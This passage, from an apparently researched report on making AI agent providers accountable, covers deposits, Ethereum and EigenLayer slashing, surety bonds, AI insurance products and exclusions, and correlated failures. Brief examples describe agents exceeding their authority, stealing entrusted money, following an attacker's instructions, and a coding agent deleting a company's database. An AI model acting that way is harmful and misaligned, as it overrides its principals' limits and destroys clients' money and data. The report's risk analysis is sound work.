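| Value of the new identity | $540 | $540 |
| Value of stealing and restarting | $65,540 | $9,540 |

In this example, stealing is profitable for any agent that handles more than about $44,600, so only the well-known agent steals. Clients who choose an agent for its excellent record may therefore be choosing the one with the strongest reason to cheat them. If restarting were free, the little-known agent would steal as well, and if restarting cost $11,000, neither agent would steal.

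The result depends heavily on patience. With *β* at 0.95 instead of 0.9, the well-known agent's future fees are worth $120,000, and it has no reason to steal $70,000. A provider that is about to go bankrupt or close down has a much lower *β*, so its good record may no longer protect clients.

A stake can partly make up for this lack of patience. If locking up money costs 3% per period, a stake of 8% of the money handled is just enough to keep the well-known agent honest in the example with *β* at 0.9. If the owner cared only about the current period, the stake would have to be about 61%. Once the stake exceeds about 14%, a better reputation makes stealing less tempting rather than more tempting.

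Gatta and colleagues also solved the full model on a computer, using 300 values each for the score, the amount of evidence and the quality of the work. Stealing was generally worthwhile at fewer levels of reputation when the stake was larger or the owner more patient. The same was true when cheats had to start again from scratch rather than keep their old identity with a lower score, because they lost more of what they had built up. The simple condition above was accurate when reputations changed by 0.1% each period, but became less reliable as they changed faster.

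The paper also proves that, assuming the agent always stays honest, a larger stake never increases the agent's effort and may reduce it. In the example, the provider charges a fee of 6% of the money handled per period, and a 20% stake costs it 0.6%, leaving 5.4%. Each new client is then worth less, so the provider has less reason to attract clients by doing good work. The paper therefore recommends the smallest stake that still deters stealing.

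This is a useful warning against demanding a huge deposit just to be safe, but the numbers shouldn't be used to set one in an actual contract. The model uses no data from real agent markets, and it assumes that a thief always loses its stake and an honest agent never does. If thefts were detected 63.6% of the time, an 8% stake would be far too small.

### Slashing on Ethereum

The word "slashing" comes from blockchains, where it works under much easier conditions than a dispute over an agent's work. On Ethereum, people called validators deposit ether, the network's currency, and earn more of it by checking new blocks of transactions. They sign their proposals and votes. According to *Proof-of-stake rewards and penalties*, a validator can lose part of its deposit in three ways:

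- It proposes two different blocks for the same slot in the chain.
- It votes for two candidates for the same block.
- It casts a vote that "surrounds" another of its votes, which amounts to trying to change history.

Each of these leaves two conflicting messages signed with the same key. Anyone can check the signatures, so nobody has to investigate or judge the case. The Ethereum Foundation's *Validated staking on eth2* (2020) explains that slashing is for validators that act in a "provably destructive manner". A validator that merely goes offline earns less and pays smaller penalties, but the network doesn't slash it.

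Even this kind of proof doesn't show intent. eth2book.info's *Part 2*, by Benjamin Edgington, reports that as far as anyone can tell, all but one of the slashings up to the time of writing happened because an operator ran the same keys on two machines, perhaps to have a backup. The exception was an attack on a relay, a service that passes blocks to validators. Edgington considers the immediate penalty, then 1 ether for a standard deposit of 32, too harsh for small operators who make this mistake. Ethereum has since cut it to 0.0078125 ether, or 1/4096 of the deposit, a figure that Figment's *Beyond the Basics* also gives.

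The network can be this lenient because one misbehaving validator can do little damage. An attack needs many validators at once, and the penalties rise steeply when many are slashed together. Eighteen days after the offence, a validator loses a further share of its deposit, equal to three times the share of all deposited ether that belongs to validators slashed around that time. If that share is 5%, each offender loses 15% of its deposit, and if it is a third, each loses everything.

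Agents don't have this protection. A single payment agent can lose a client's $5,000 on its own, so the penalty has to be large even for a single breach. Harsher penalties for simultaneous breaches might still be useful against a provider that sends a faulty update to all its clients without testing it. But the provider would then owe the highest penalties just when all its clients were claiming their losses.

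Some of the supplier agent's promises can be enforced almost like Ethereum's rules, because signed messages can prove a breach. If the agent pays the same invoice twice, the client can produce both signed instructions, and a single one is enough to prove that the agent exceeded its $1,000 limit. But signatures can't show that the provider never phoned a supplier, or that the agent should have recognised a forged invoice. Somebody has to decide such cases from incomplete records, which again leads to the missed breaches and mistaken penalties that make the deposit so expensive.

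### What restaking services slash for

Restaking lets people pledge ether they have already staked on Ethereum as a guarantee for another service. EigenLayer is the best-known restaking system, and its slashing (forfeiture of the pledge) went live on 17 April 2025, according to The Defiant's *EigenLayer Activates Mainnet Slashing on April 17* (2025). Each service sets its own slashing conditions, and the companies that run its software, called operators, decide whether to accept them. Eigen Labs' *Slashing Update for AVSs Mainnet Launch* describes slashing as a response to commitments that are "provably broken".

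EigenCloud's *Slashing Goes Live on Mainnet* gives technical examples. LayerZero, which passes messages between blockchains, wanted to guarantee their delivery. Infura wanted its network to guarantee uptime and response times for apps that need blockchain data. Both plans were still on a test network, so nobody had paid a penalty yet. Guaranteeing uptime also goes further than Ethereum, which doesn't slash validators for being offline, and it requires someone to measure uptime.

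The services closest to AI agents check whether a provider ran the model it promised. *Repeated-Game Security for Restaking-Based Verifiable Inference* (2026) lists three such systems, EigenAI, VeriLLM and Sertn. They repeat randomly chosen queries, compare the results and slash providers that gave a false answer. This could catch a provider that secretly switched the supplier agent to a cheaper model, but it wouldn't help if the promised model ran correctly and approved a forged invoice.

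The same paper describes how a stake that deters cheating on one query can fail to deter it over many, a flaw that also affects ordinary deposits. Suppose a provider stakes $1,000 and saves one cent per query by using a cheaper model. The system rechecks one query in a thousand and takes 10% of the stake each time it catches the provider. For the first query, cheating saves one cent and costs ten cents on average. Over a million queries, though, it saves $10,000, and the provider can never lose more than the $1,000 it staked. Taking the whole stake after one breach and excluding the provider until it posts a new one would solve this. The supplier's contract should likewise stop the agent from making payments until the provider has replaced any money it forfeited.

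The person who loses the stake may not be the one who ran the service. EigenLayer's operators can use ether that other people have delegated to them, and those people share the loss. Delegators can move their ether to a more careful operator, but only if they can tell which operators are careful. A client of an AI agent's provider should ask how much of the deposit belongs to the provider, because a provider that forfeits other people's money loses some goodwill and future business but may keep all of its own savings.

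Slashing conditions can also change after people have pledged their money. EigenLayer's Protocol Council reviewed a proposal to make a service wait 17.5 days before it can appoint a different slasher, the program that takes the stakes (matt.nelson, 2026). One reviewer warned that a service could avoid the delay by keeping the same slasher and replacing the code inside it. Another doubted that a delay would protect people who couldn't understand what had changed. The council approved the proposal but asked for clearer documentation. Changing terms can also hurt a client, because a provider that can rewrite the definition of a breach could avoid forfeiting its deposit.

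The forfeited money may not go to the injured party. EigenLayer burned it when slashing launched, meaning it destroyed the money or put it permanently out of reach. According to EigenCloud's documentation, a service can now name a recipient instead when it sets up a group of operators. But ether that people stake directly can't go to a recipient and stays locked forever. Burning the money deters operators without tempting anyone to make false claims, but it would leave the supplier agent's client $5,000 short.

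### Deposits without a blockchain

The simplest deposit for the supplier agent is cash held by a bank or escrow agent. The provider can also pay a bank or surety company a fee to guarantee payment on its behalf.

In a surety bond, a third party called the surety, usually an insurance company, promises to pay the client up to a fixed amount if the provider breaks the contract. A performance bond is a type of surety bond, common in construction, that guarantees a job will be completed. If the contractor abandons a half-finished school, the surety may pay the owner or arrange for another contractor to finish it.

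Under a surety bond, the surety pays the client's claim and the provider must then repay the surety. The surety normally requires the provider to agree to this in writing before it issues the bond, and the owners of a small company often have to guarantee the repayment personally. The surety bears the loss only if it can't recover the money from the provider or those owners. This duty to repay is the main difference from ordinary insurance, in which the insurer expects to pay some claims out of its premiums.

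| Form | Who pays the client | Who bears the loss in the end | What the provider has to tie up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cash deposit | The bank or escrow agent that holds it | The provider | The full amount |
| Bank guarantee | The bank | The provider, unless it can't repay the bank | Collateral or part of its credit line |
| Surety bond | The surety | The provider, unless it can't repay the surety | A premium and sometimes collateral |
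| Stake in a smart contract | The contract | Whoever supplied the stake | The full amount |

Because the provider has to repay the surety, it has almost as much reason to be careful as if it had deposited cash. A personal guarantee can strengthen the incentive, since the owners of a failed company can't escape the debt by starting another. The surety also has a reason to examine the provider's accounts and past performance before issuing the bond. But if a fraudster deceives the surety and disappears, the surety pays the client even though the bond didn't deter the fraud.

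The wording determines what the client has to prove. With a conditional bond, the client has to show that the provider broke the contract, and the surety can dispute the claim. An on-demand guarantee, which banks often issue in international trade, pays when the client submits a demand in the agreed form. Except in cases of fraud, the provider can dispute the demand only after paying. This protects a client that can't get the provider's logs, but it gives an unreasonable client a lot of power. For the supplier agent, a guarantee that pays when the client presents an arbitrator's decision would be fairer.

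Bonds can also protect third parties. The Miller Act of 1935 requires contractors on larger US federal construction projects to post a performance bond, which protects the government, and a separate payment bond, which protects workers and suppliers if the contractor doesn't pay them. With a similar bond for an AI agent, a supplier could claim directly on the bond if the agent sent the supplier's payment to a fraudster. The supplier wouldn't need a contract with the provider or have to show that negligence law covers its loss.

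### The cost of idle capital

A provider that could earn 12% a year on its cash gives up about $74 a month, or 15% of the fee, by depositing $7,362, and about $11 a month by depositing $1,072. Surety bond premiums vary with the provider's credit. At 3% a year, a $7,362 bond would cost about $18 a month, but sureties often charge a minimum premium, which makes small bonds relatively expensive.

With a stake of $1,072, the honest provider receives a $500 fee, spends $300 on payee checks, expects to lose $105 to mistaken penalties and gives up $11 in earnings on the deposit. That leaves $84 for its staff, servers and rented model. If a review reduces mistaken penalties to 1%, the provider has about $173 left. Better evidence may therefore help a provider this close to making a loss more than cheaper capital would.

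Gatta and colleagues suggest paying interest on the deposit, which reduces its cost without weakening the penalty. They also suggest accepting assets that have few other uses, but this is risky if the asset is a digital token that the provider issued itself. If the provider deposits tokens worth $7,362 and their price falls by 80% when news of a theft gets out, the client can collect only about $1,472. An interest-bearing bank account or short-term government bonds would be safer.

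A single deposit shared by many clients can be too small to deter the most profitable theft, which is stealing from all of them at once. The provider with 200 clients and $200,000 in the bank would need about $214,000 to give each client a separate deposit of $1,072, so it might offer a shared deposit of $50,000 instead. That could easily cover a few unrelated breaches. But if the provider stole $1,000 from every client at once, it would gain $200,000 and lose the $50,000 deposit plus at most $100,000 in fees.

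Accidents can also hit many clients together. *Collateral Architecture and Correlated Slashing in Liquid Restaking* (2026) points out that stakes can suffer losses at the same time because they depend on the same operator, software or cloud company. One faulty update could harm all 200 clients. If each lost $1,000, the shared $50,000 would pay 25 cents for each dollar lost.

Hua and colleagues suggest that restaking might let providers use the same capital more efficiently, but they haven't tested this or worked out how large the payouts and reserves should be. EigenLayer has added a way to reserve part of a stake so that only one service can slash it. This gives the service a more dependable guarantee but loses some of the savings that made restaking attractive.

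### Small providers

Deposits favour providers with money, who aren't necessarily the careful ones. A two-person company with 20 clients would need about $21,000 if it staked $1,072 per client, and about $147,000 if it staked $7,362. A surety may not help, because it may refuse a young company with no financial history or demand cash collateral. If every client insisted on a large deposit, a few big companies could end up with most of the market, and clients would pay more and have fewer providers to choose from.

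A small provider can avoid this by controlling less money. With no deposit and *V* still at zero, the $500 fee deters thefts of up to $318, so the client could start by capping monthly payments to new accounts at that amount. If the provider then left $100 of each month's fee in a deposit account, the cap could rise to $636 after five months and to just over $1,000 after eleven. Both sides would know in advance how the cap would grow, and the provider wouldn't have to borrow, but the client's staff would have to approve more payments in the meantime.

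A marketplace could also put up deposits for new providers and charge them a fee. It sees many of their jobs, so it may be able to judge them better than a surety that mainly looks at their financial accounts. It should still make providers repay at least part of any forfeited deposit. Otherwise, the deposit would protect clients but give providers little reason to take care.

### Harms larger than any deposit

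The stake needed to deter a breach depends on what the provider gains from it, not on how much harm it causes. Suppose a contract requires a provider to test an update. Skipping the test would save the provider $300, but a faulty update could destroy records worth $1 million. If the client has a 50% chance of discovering the breach, the risk of losing the $500 fee and a $100 stake is enough to cancel the gain. But the stake would cover almost none of the damage. A small deposit may therefore deter a known shortcut even when no affordable deposit could cover the client's loss.

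A deposit works only against shortcuts that the contract names and somebody can detect, so it does little about dangers that nobody foresaw when writing the contract. It also does little against someone who wants to cause the harm. If a competitor offers the provider $100,000 for the client's customer list, a deposit of $1,072 is too small to deter the sale. With a 50% chance of detection, the deposit would have to be about $199,500. Few small providers have that much, and a monthly fee of $500 wouldn't pay for tying it up.

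Chandra and colleagues exclude catastrophic and irreversible harm from their system and rely instead on a separate safety limit that no amount of financial support can raise. The client can apply the same principle by denying the agent access to the customer list. Paying the deposit doesn't give the provider permission to break its promise, so the contract should also let the client claim any loss above that amount.

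## Insuring the losses that deposits do not cover

No affordable deposit would cover the loss of records worth $1 million. Insurance spreads such a cost over many firms. Each pays a small premium, and the insurer uses the premiums to compensate the few that suffer a loss. Unlike a surety, the insurer doesn't normally ask the policyholder for repayment.

### Buying cover for an agent

The client can insure its own losses (first-party cover), or the provider can insure itself against claims from clients and suppliers (liability cover). A liability policy pays only what the provider legally owes. If the contract caps the provider's liability at $500, the client gets at most $500 from the provider's insurer, even if the policy's limit is higher. Jesús Santos, a co-founder of the start-up Harbor, says in Exame's *Startup capta US$ 10 milhões para monitorar agentes de IA* (2026) that such caps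 are common. A client whose contract has one needs first-party cover for losses above the cap.

The buyer first describes the agent's model, tools, permissions and the sums it handles. The insurer or a testing company then examines the agent, and the insurer either refuses cover or quotes its terms. For the supplier agent, they might look like this:

| Term | Meaning | Invented policy |
|---|---|---|
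| Deductible | The part of each loss that the policyholder bears | $1,000 |
| Limit | The most the insurer pays for one loss | $4,000 |
| Exclusions | Losses the insurer won't pay for | Payments for which the client waived the payee checks |
| Conditions | What the policyholder has to do | Keep the bank's spending cap, save the logs, report a loss within 30 days |
| Premium | The price | $100 a month |

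If a fraudster gets the whole $5,000, the client reports the loss and hands over the payment records. The insurer checks the exclusions and conditions, then pays $4,000.

The insurer bases the premium on the average payout. In the earlier example, the agent has a 2% chance of losing the $5,000 if the provider does its payee checks, so the insurer expects to pay $80 a month (2% of $4,000). It adds 25% for expenses, profit and the cost of its capital, which makes the premium $100. Without the checks, the chance of a loss is 12% and the premium is $600.

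Insurers usually get such percentages from years of claims, but agents have no comparable history. Harbor therefore measures each agent directly. It examines the agent's design and the logs of its past decisions, picks the relevant risks from a list of 45, and estimates how often each failure occurs and what it costs. It repeats the measurement whenever the model, tools or data change, and adjusts the price. Repeating it is sensible because a provider can replace the model halfway through a one-year policy.

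The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company (AIUC), a start-up whose co-founder Rune Kvist used to work at Anthropic, links insurance to a certificate called AIUC-1. To get it, an agent faces more than 5,000 simulated attacks and other difficult situations, according to AIUC's *ElevenLabs secures first-of-its-kind AI Agent insurance* (2026). The audit firm Schellman (2026) collects evidence about the controls of the company seeking the certificate, while AIUC runs the tests, repeats them every quarter and issues the certificate. AI helps run and analyse the tests, but people make the final check, according to TecnoAndroid's *AIUC-1*.

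Passing 5,000 tests is useful evidence, but it isn't enough to set a premium. AIUC chooses difficult cases, so the failure rate in the tests isn't the rate in ordinary work. Even if the cases were a random sample and the agent passed them all, its true failure rate could be as high as 0.06%, by the rule of thumb used earlier for first payments. An agent that takes 10,000 actions a month could then fail about six times a month.

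AIUC also has a conflict of interest. *What to Make of AIUC-1, a New AI Agent Certification* points out that it writes the standard, tests the agents, issues the certificates, accredits the auditors and sells the insurance that the certificate makes possible. Credit-rating agencies had a similar conflict before the 2008 financial crisis, because the companies they rated also paid them. AIUC's founders reply that losses on certified agents would hurt AIUC itself. How much they would hurt depends on AIUC's share of each loss, and according to its announcement, "leading insurers" provide the cover.

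### How insurance changes the care people take

The $500 gap between the two premiums gives a provider that buys its own policy a good reason to spend $300 on payee checks. This works only if the insurer can tell which providers do the checks. If half do and the insurer can't tell which, it has to charge everyone about $350. Careful providers then pay $350 for cover that costs the insurer $80 in claims, and some will stop buying it. The remaining customers are riskier on average, so the premium rises again, a process economists call adverse selection.

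Moral hazard is a separate problem, in which people take less care because they are insured. With full cover and a flat premium, a provider that skips the checks saves $300 and loses nothing. A deductible helps, but it has to reach the $3,000 break-even point calculated earlier, which leaves the policy covering only $2,000 of a $5,000 loss.

Clients can become careless too. A finance manager with full cover might raise the bank's cap on payments to new accounts because approving payments above it is tedious. *When Agent Automation Becomes Profitable* (2026) recommends coinsurance, in which the policyholder pays a share of every loss. It also argues that the provider must always remain liable for part of the damage, because otherwise the provider will spend as little as it can on safety.

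Policy conditions can be more precise than a deductible. An insurer could require the client to set a spending cap at its bank, which is easy to verify. Insurers can also refuse to cover uses they consider too dangerous. Newsmax reports that the specialist insurer Armilla tests models before covering them and avoids medical diagnosis and mental-health applications.

But a strict condition can hurt the wrong party. If the insurer rejects the client's claim because the provider skipped a check, the client loses $5,000 because of a failure it couldn't see. It would be fairer for the insurer to pay the client and then recover the money from the provider.

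Evidence from other kinds of insurance is mixed. The economists Yizhou Jin and Shoshana Vasserman studied an American car insurer and found that drivers became about 30% safer while the insurer monitored them for a possible discount. But Alma Cohen and Rajeev Dehejia found in 2004 that traffic deaths rose as more American drivers became insured, apparently because insurance without monitoring made people less careful.

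Nuclear insurers send specialised engineers to inspect power plants, according to *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* (2024). They also model how an accident could happen, because too few accidents have happened for ordinary statistics. The paper predicts that insurers will do the same for catastrophic AI risks, though it says such methods reduce moral hazard without removing it. Nuclear plants are also heavily regulated, so it is hard to know how much of their safety record is due to insurers.

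The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Daniel Schwarcz argued in 2022 that insurers do much less to reduce risk than supporters of "regulation by insurance" believe. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) separates what insurers could do about a risk from the conditions under which they actually do it. Insurers could do a lot about the risks from agents, because they can test an agent thousands of times and read its logs. Harbor's software can also block a payment that breaks the client's rules. But insurers looking for their first customers may be tempted to ask fewer questions than their competitors. No published work yet seems to compare losses from insured and uninsured agents.

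### The Agentic Risk Standard

The Agentic Risk Standard, which Hua and colleagues published in April 2026, combines insurance with a provider's deposit. It has two tracks. The fee track is the escrow described earlier, and the other track is for the entrusted funds:

1. The provider asks an underwriter to cover the release of the client's money.
2. The underwriter refuses or quotes a premium and the collateral that the provider must put up.
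3. The client pays the premium, and the provider locks up the collateral.
4. The custodian releases the money, and the agent does the job.
5. The provider submits evidence, such as a bank receipt, and the evaluator checks it.
6. After a covered failure, the provider can forfeit its collateral, and the underwriter reimburses the client up to the agreed limit.

In the paper's example, a user wants to convert $10 into Canadian dollars. The fee is $2, the premium is 20 cents and the provider's collateral is $1. If the user refuses to pay the premium or the provider refuses to post the collateral, the job can go ahead only after a person signs a statement accepting the whole risk, so somebody has to notice that the money is unprotected.

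The standard doesn't prescribe a way of pricing the risk, but Hua and colleagues use a simple one in their simulation. Let *p* be the true chance of a covered loss. An underwriter that wrongly flags harmless jobs at a rate *fp* and misses harmful ones at a rate *fn* estimates this chance as

*q* = *p*(1 − *fn*) + (1 − *p*)*fp*

The provider has to put up a share *σ* of the client's money *M* as collateral:

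*σ* = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*s*(*q* − *m*)))

The share is 50% when the estimated risk equals *m*, and *s* determines how steeply it rises around that point. The premium is the expected loss that the collateral doesn't cover, plus a loading *λ* for costs and profit:

*premium* = (1 + *λ*) × *q* × (1 − *σ*) × *M*

For the supplier agent's $5,000, with *m* at 0.20, *s* at 10 and a loading of 20%, the formulas give:

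| | Estimated risk | Collateral | Premium |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accurate underwriter, checks done | 2% | $709 | $103 |
| Accurate underwriter, checks skipped | 12% | $1,550 | $497 |
| *fp* 5%, *fn* 10%, checks done | 6.7% | $1,046 | $318 |
| *fp* 5%, *fn* 10%, checks skipped | 15.2% | $1,911 | $563 |

With an accurate underwriter, doing the checks lowers the premium by $394. But the client pays the premium, so the provider benefits only if the client pays a higher fee in return or prefers it to a competitor. The provider bears any loss of collateral itself, but skipping the checks raises that loss by only $172 on average, less than the $300 it saves. The less accurate underwriter charges a careful provider's client three times as much as the accurate one does, and its discount for doing the checks is only $245.

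A low premium also doesn't prove that an agent is safe. If the agent lost the money half the time, an accurate underwriter would charge only $142, because the provider would have to put up $4,763.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs, with a median value of about $55 and an average failure rate of 15%. They invented the failure rates, so a client can't use the results to estimate what insurance would really cost or save. They also assumed how clients and providers would behave. Clients buy cover if the premium is below their own rough estimate of the expected loss. Providers agree to put up collateral 90% of the time if the amount is tiny, but only 10% of the time if it equals the client's money. After a refusal, half the clients cancel, and the others go ahead without cover.

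With accurate estimates and no loading, clients chose cover for 44.6% of jobs, and their losses were 61% lower than without insurance. The underwriter ended up $1,412 in debt. It finished with $3,419 at a loading of 10%, and did best at 60%, finishing with $9,431. At a loading of 100%, clients chose cover for only 12.6% of jobs, and their losses were 24% lower than without insurance.

Hua and colleagues conclude from the underwriter's debt that a premium without a loading, a margin above expected payouts, is too low. But under their formulas, an underwriter charging that premium breaks even on average, so another run could have ended in profit. Their conclusion is right in practice, because an underwriter with no margin can't build up reserves for periods of unusually high payouts. The figures for client losses also leave out the premiums. Clients as a group pay for the underwriter's payouts,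 although each one exchanges an unpredictable loss for a predictable cost.

Missing dangerous jobs was much worse for the underwriter. When it missed all of them and raised no false alarms, its premium fell to zero, clients chose cover for 82% of jobs, and it ended $67,483 in debt. Client losses fell by as much as 91% in this part of the experiment, but only because the simulated underwriter kept paying claims after it ran out of money.

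The paper doesn't report how often providers refused to put up collateral. Under its assumptions, half would refuse if the underwriter asked for collateral worth half the client's money, and a quarter of such jobs would never take place. Depending on the values of *m* and *s*, clients chose cover for 10.6% to 30.1% of jobs, and their losses fell by 16% to 44%.

The paper also reports that collateral prevents failures, but its figures conflict. For one set of tests, it gives the largest reduction as about 19%, then reports reductions of 40% to 42%. Failures fell because some risky jobs didn't go ahead. The simulated providers never changed how careful they were, so the experiment can't show how much moral hazard there would be.

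### A market of insurer agents

A proposal from December 2025 would create a market of competing insurers, which could themselves be software agents. *Insured Agents* (Hu and Chen, 2026) proposes that an insurer post the stake for the provider. The provider pays a premium, may add a deductible, and lets the insurer read its private logs. Clients see only a signed certificate of cover, not the logs.

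A client that loses money files a claim with evidence and a small bond. If the insurer refuses to pay, the client can post a second bond, which the insurer must match, and a verifier decides the case. The loser forfeits its bond and pays the verifier's fee. Most cases should never reach the verifier, because an insurer that expects to lose would save money by paying at once.

Several insurers can cover the same agent. For the supplier agent, one might test whether forged invoices fool the model, and another might check the spending limits. A "master insurer" would rely on both and post the final stake. Each specialist can then assess the risks it knows best, but a mistake by one can mislead the master insurer.

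Hu and Chen prove that honesty is a stable outcome under three conditions. It must be worthwhile for a client to appeal, the insurer's stake must cover the loss, and the provider must satisfy

*A* + *V* > *G*

Here *A* is the provider's own deductible, and *V* (future business) and *G* (the gain from cheating) are as before. The insurer's stake doesn't appear in this condition. A provider that plans to disappear with $5,000 has no future business to lose, so it would still have to put up more than $5,000 of its own money. The scheme therefore mainly helps established providers, which can avoid tying up a large deposit.

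The proof also assumes that the verifier never makes a mistake. If only 63.6% of breaches were detected, *A* and *V* together would have to exceed about $7,862. Hu and Chen list collusion between insurers and agents, moral hazard, and failures shared by many agents as open problems.

Their insurers would lock up stakes on a blockchain, but insurance doesn't need a blockchain, because regulators already require insurance companies to hold enough capital to pay claims, and a policyholder can sue an insurer that refuses to pay. The Agentic Risk Standard also works with ordinary bank transfers.

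### What a client can buy in late 2026

Several companies now sell or have announced cover for AI agents:

- Munich Re, one of the largest reinsurers (companies that insure other insurers), covers errors by AI models up to $50 million, according to Hindustan Times' *AI runs into its next big obstacle*.
- Armilla offers up to $25 million per organisation through Lloyd's of London, an insurance marketplace. Armilla AI (2026) lists wrong decisions and improper use of tools among the agent failures it covers. This is liability cover, so it suits a provider better than a client that has lost its own money.
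- Testudo is a British AI insurer that also works through Lloyd's.
- AIUC's first customer was ElevenLabs, a maker of voice agents, which took out its policy in February 2026.
- Harbor covers six kinds of failure, including unauthorised actions and data leaks. It sets the price, and partner insurers bear the risk. It hasn't named them or published its limits, exclusions or prices.
- Cowbell has announced a policy for small and medium-sized American companies that use agents. It is due to become available on 1 January 2027, according to the National Law Review.

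Cowbell's policy is the closest match for the client in the supplier example. Bacudo (2026) reports in *Cowbell launches AI liability cover for small firms* that it covers both the client's own losses and claims by others. Insured incidents include an agent exceeding its authority, acting without a required approval or following an attacker's instructions. In one of Cowbell's examples, an agent misreads approvals and pays some invoices twice, and a supplier then goes bankrupt and can't return all the money. Before setting the terms, Cowbell looks at how well the company monitors its agents, how much authority it gives them and what controls it uses.

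The policy is "non-admitted", which means state regulators haven't approved its terms and state guarantee funds generally won't pay if the insurer fails. A client should check the insurer's finances as well as the policy's wording.

These announcements and the press coverage of them mention no paid claim for an agent's mistake and no figures on losses. Insurers often keep claims confidential, so some may have paid claims without announcing it. Without data on claims and losses, outsiders cannot tell whether the premiums are fair or how readily these insurers pay.

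### Exclusions in ordinary policies

A company may already have some cover without knowing it, because many older policies don't mention AI. Insurers call this "silent" cover. The insurance broker Aon estimates that silent cover accounts for more than 90% of insured AI risks, according to Hindustan Times. *Insurance Industry May Be Unprepared for Agentic AI Risks* (PYMNTS, 2026) cites a similar figure from a report that AIUC wrote with researchers from Anthropic and OpenAI. Some people in the industry dismiss warnings about silent cover as marketing for new AI policies. Even so, a client with silent cover may not find out whether it is insured until after a loss.

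AI Central's *The coverage gap* reports that three large insurers, AIG, WR Berkley and Great American, asked American state regulators for permission to exclude AI-related claims. WR Berkley's proposed wording would exclude claims tied to "any actual or alleged use" of AI, which could include a claim over a supplier payment just because an agent sent it. AIG said it had no immediate plans to use its exclusions.

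In January 2026, Verisk's ISO unit, which writes standard policy wording for the American market, introduced two optional exclusions for generative AI in general liability policies. CG 40 47 removes cover for bodily injury and property damage as well as for personal and advertising injury, such as defamation. CG 40 48 removes cover only for personal and advertising injury. Verisk is considering further exclusions for AI agents.

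Neither form matters much for the supplier agent, since general liability insurance doesn't normally cover a purely financial loss such as a payment to a fraudster. Exclusions matter more in professional liability policies, which cover a firm's mistakes in its work for clients. If the provider's policy has such an exclusion, the provider may have to pay the client with its own money.

Cyber insurance is moving the other way. Infosecurity Magazine's *When AI Causes the Loss, Which Insurance Policy Actually Pays?* (2026) describes insurers that now expressly cover some losses caused by AI, though sometimes with much lower limits. A $5 million policy may pay only $500,000 for an AI claim. Cyber policies also tend to be written for break-ins by an intruder. PocketOS's coding agent used a valid access token when it deleted the company's database, so a policy that covers only break-ins might not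 have paid.

Marsh, the largest insurance broker, has called AI exclusions a "backward step" and says it will advise clients to look elsewhere if their insurer imposes them. Marsh makes money by arranging insurance, but it is right that exclusions can lead to more disputes. If an exclusion is clear, the client at least knows to buy separate cover. The client should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers an agent that uses valid passwords to send money to the wrong account.

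### When one fault hits every client

Insurance works best when losses happen independently. Suppose 1,000 clients each have a 1% chance per month of losing $1,000. The insurer expects ten claims a month, totaling $10,000. If the losses are independent, more than 20 clients will claim in only about one or two months out of 1,000, so a fairly small reserve is enough.

Now suppose that all 1,000 agents run on the same model, and that the only danger is a fault in the model that hits all of them at once in 1% of months. Each client's risk is unchanged, and the insurer still pays $10,000 a month on average, but it pays nothing in 99% of months and $1 million in the rest. If it charges a total of $12,500 a month in premiums, it needs 80 months to collect $1 million, and there is a 55% chance that the fault will occur within that time.

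The insurer could keep $1 million in reserve, but its investors would want to be paid for the risk. If they ask for 6% a year more than the reserve earns in safe investments, that adds $5,000 a month, half as much again as the expected claims. Reinsurance can spread the loss over more companies, but they will charge for it too.

A failure of a widely used AI model could cause many claims at once, as a hurricane does. Insurers already cope with hurricanes, but *The Insurability Frontier of AI Risk* (2026) explains why the model failure is harder to insure. Hurricane damage has an external cause and depends on something measurable, such as wind speed. A hurricane also stays in one region, so an insurer can balance houses in Florida with houses in France, whereas companies in both places may use the same AI model. Kevin Kalinich of Aon has said that insurers could absorb a loss of $400 million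 or $500 million at one company, but not thousands of claims from one upstream failure.

Agents that run on different models can still fail together. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026) lists herd behaviour as one such risk. For example, many trading agents might sell the same asset because they see one another selling it.

An insurer can limit how many of its customers depend on one model, but there are only a few leading developers, so it can't spread the risk very far. It can also require providers to introduce updates gradually. If the provider in the example updates 100 clients first and discovers the fault before updating the rest, the loss is $100,000 instead of $1 million. This requirement costs little and reduces the damage, so it is better than merely excluding shared failures from coverage.

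Some policies do exclude them, and others cap the total payout for one event. If the cap in the example is $250,000, each client gets only $250 of the $1,000 it lost. A client comparing policies should therefore check for a limit per event as well as the limit per claim.

An insurer can also pay a fixed sum whenever a defined event occurs, such as the developer confirming a faulty update. It can then pay 1,000 clients quickly without investigating each loss. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* notes that fixed payouts reduce moral hazard but may differ from the actual loss. With a payout of $1,000, a client that lost $5,000 would be $4,000 short, and one that lost nothing would make a profit.

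### Whether governments should cover the largest losses

Some people in the industry want the US government to pay for AI losses above a certain size. Private insurers can't offer nearly enough cover for the largest risks. George Lewin-Smith, the chief executive of Testudo, told the Wall Street Journal that the biggest AI companies would buy billions of dollars of cover, but that such cover "doesn't exist on planet Earth". The AIUC report estimates that an AI catastrophe could cause about $100 billion in direct damage, and trillions in wider losses if insurers then withdrew from AI. AIUC would benefit from a larger market, so its estimate deserves some caution.

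After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many insurers stopped covering terrorism, and in 2002 Congress agreed to share very large losses with them. Insurers could then offer cover again because they knew the most they might have to pay. A similar promise for AI might keep insurers in the market and preserve whatever testing and monitoring they require. Governments may end up paying after a catastrophe anyway, so it is better to agree on the terms and charge for the protection beforehand.

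The main argument against a backstop is moral hazard on a larger scale. If taxpayers bear the worst losses, AI developers have less reason to prevent them, and insurers have less reason to check that they do. The terrorism programme charges insurers nothing in advance. Doing the same for AI would subsidise some of the world's richest companies, which can afford to pay for many of their own accidents. Terrorism cover also doesn't encourage attacks, whereas a backstop for AI could lead companies to test their models less. And nobody knows how to calculate a fair fee for covering a catastrophe that has never happened.

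Governments could also require AI companies to buy insurance. *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* argues that a mandate would prevent adverse selection, because careful companies couldn't opt out of insurance, and would keep premiums down by spreading the risk. But if no insurer offers enough cover, a mandate amounts to a ban. A government that wants neither a ban nor a subsidy could combine a mandate with a backstop. It should then charge risky developers more, make private insurers pay a meaningful share of each loss, and reclaim money from any developer that ignored agreed safety rules.

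The provider of the supplier agent doesn't need any of this. Even $1 million of losses in a month is small for a reinsurer, and gradual updates and spending caps can reduce that amount. A backstop makes sense only for losses that could bankrupt the insurers.

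## Deciding whether a blockchain is needed

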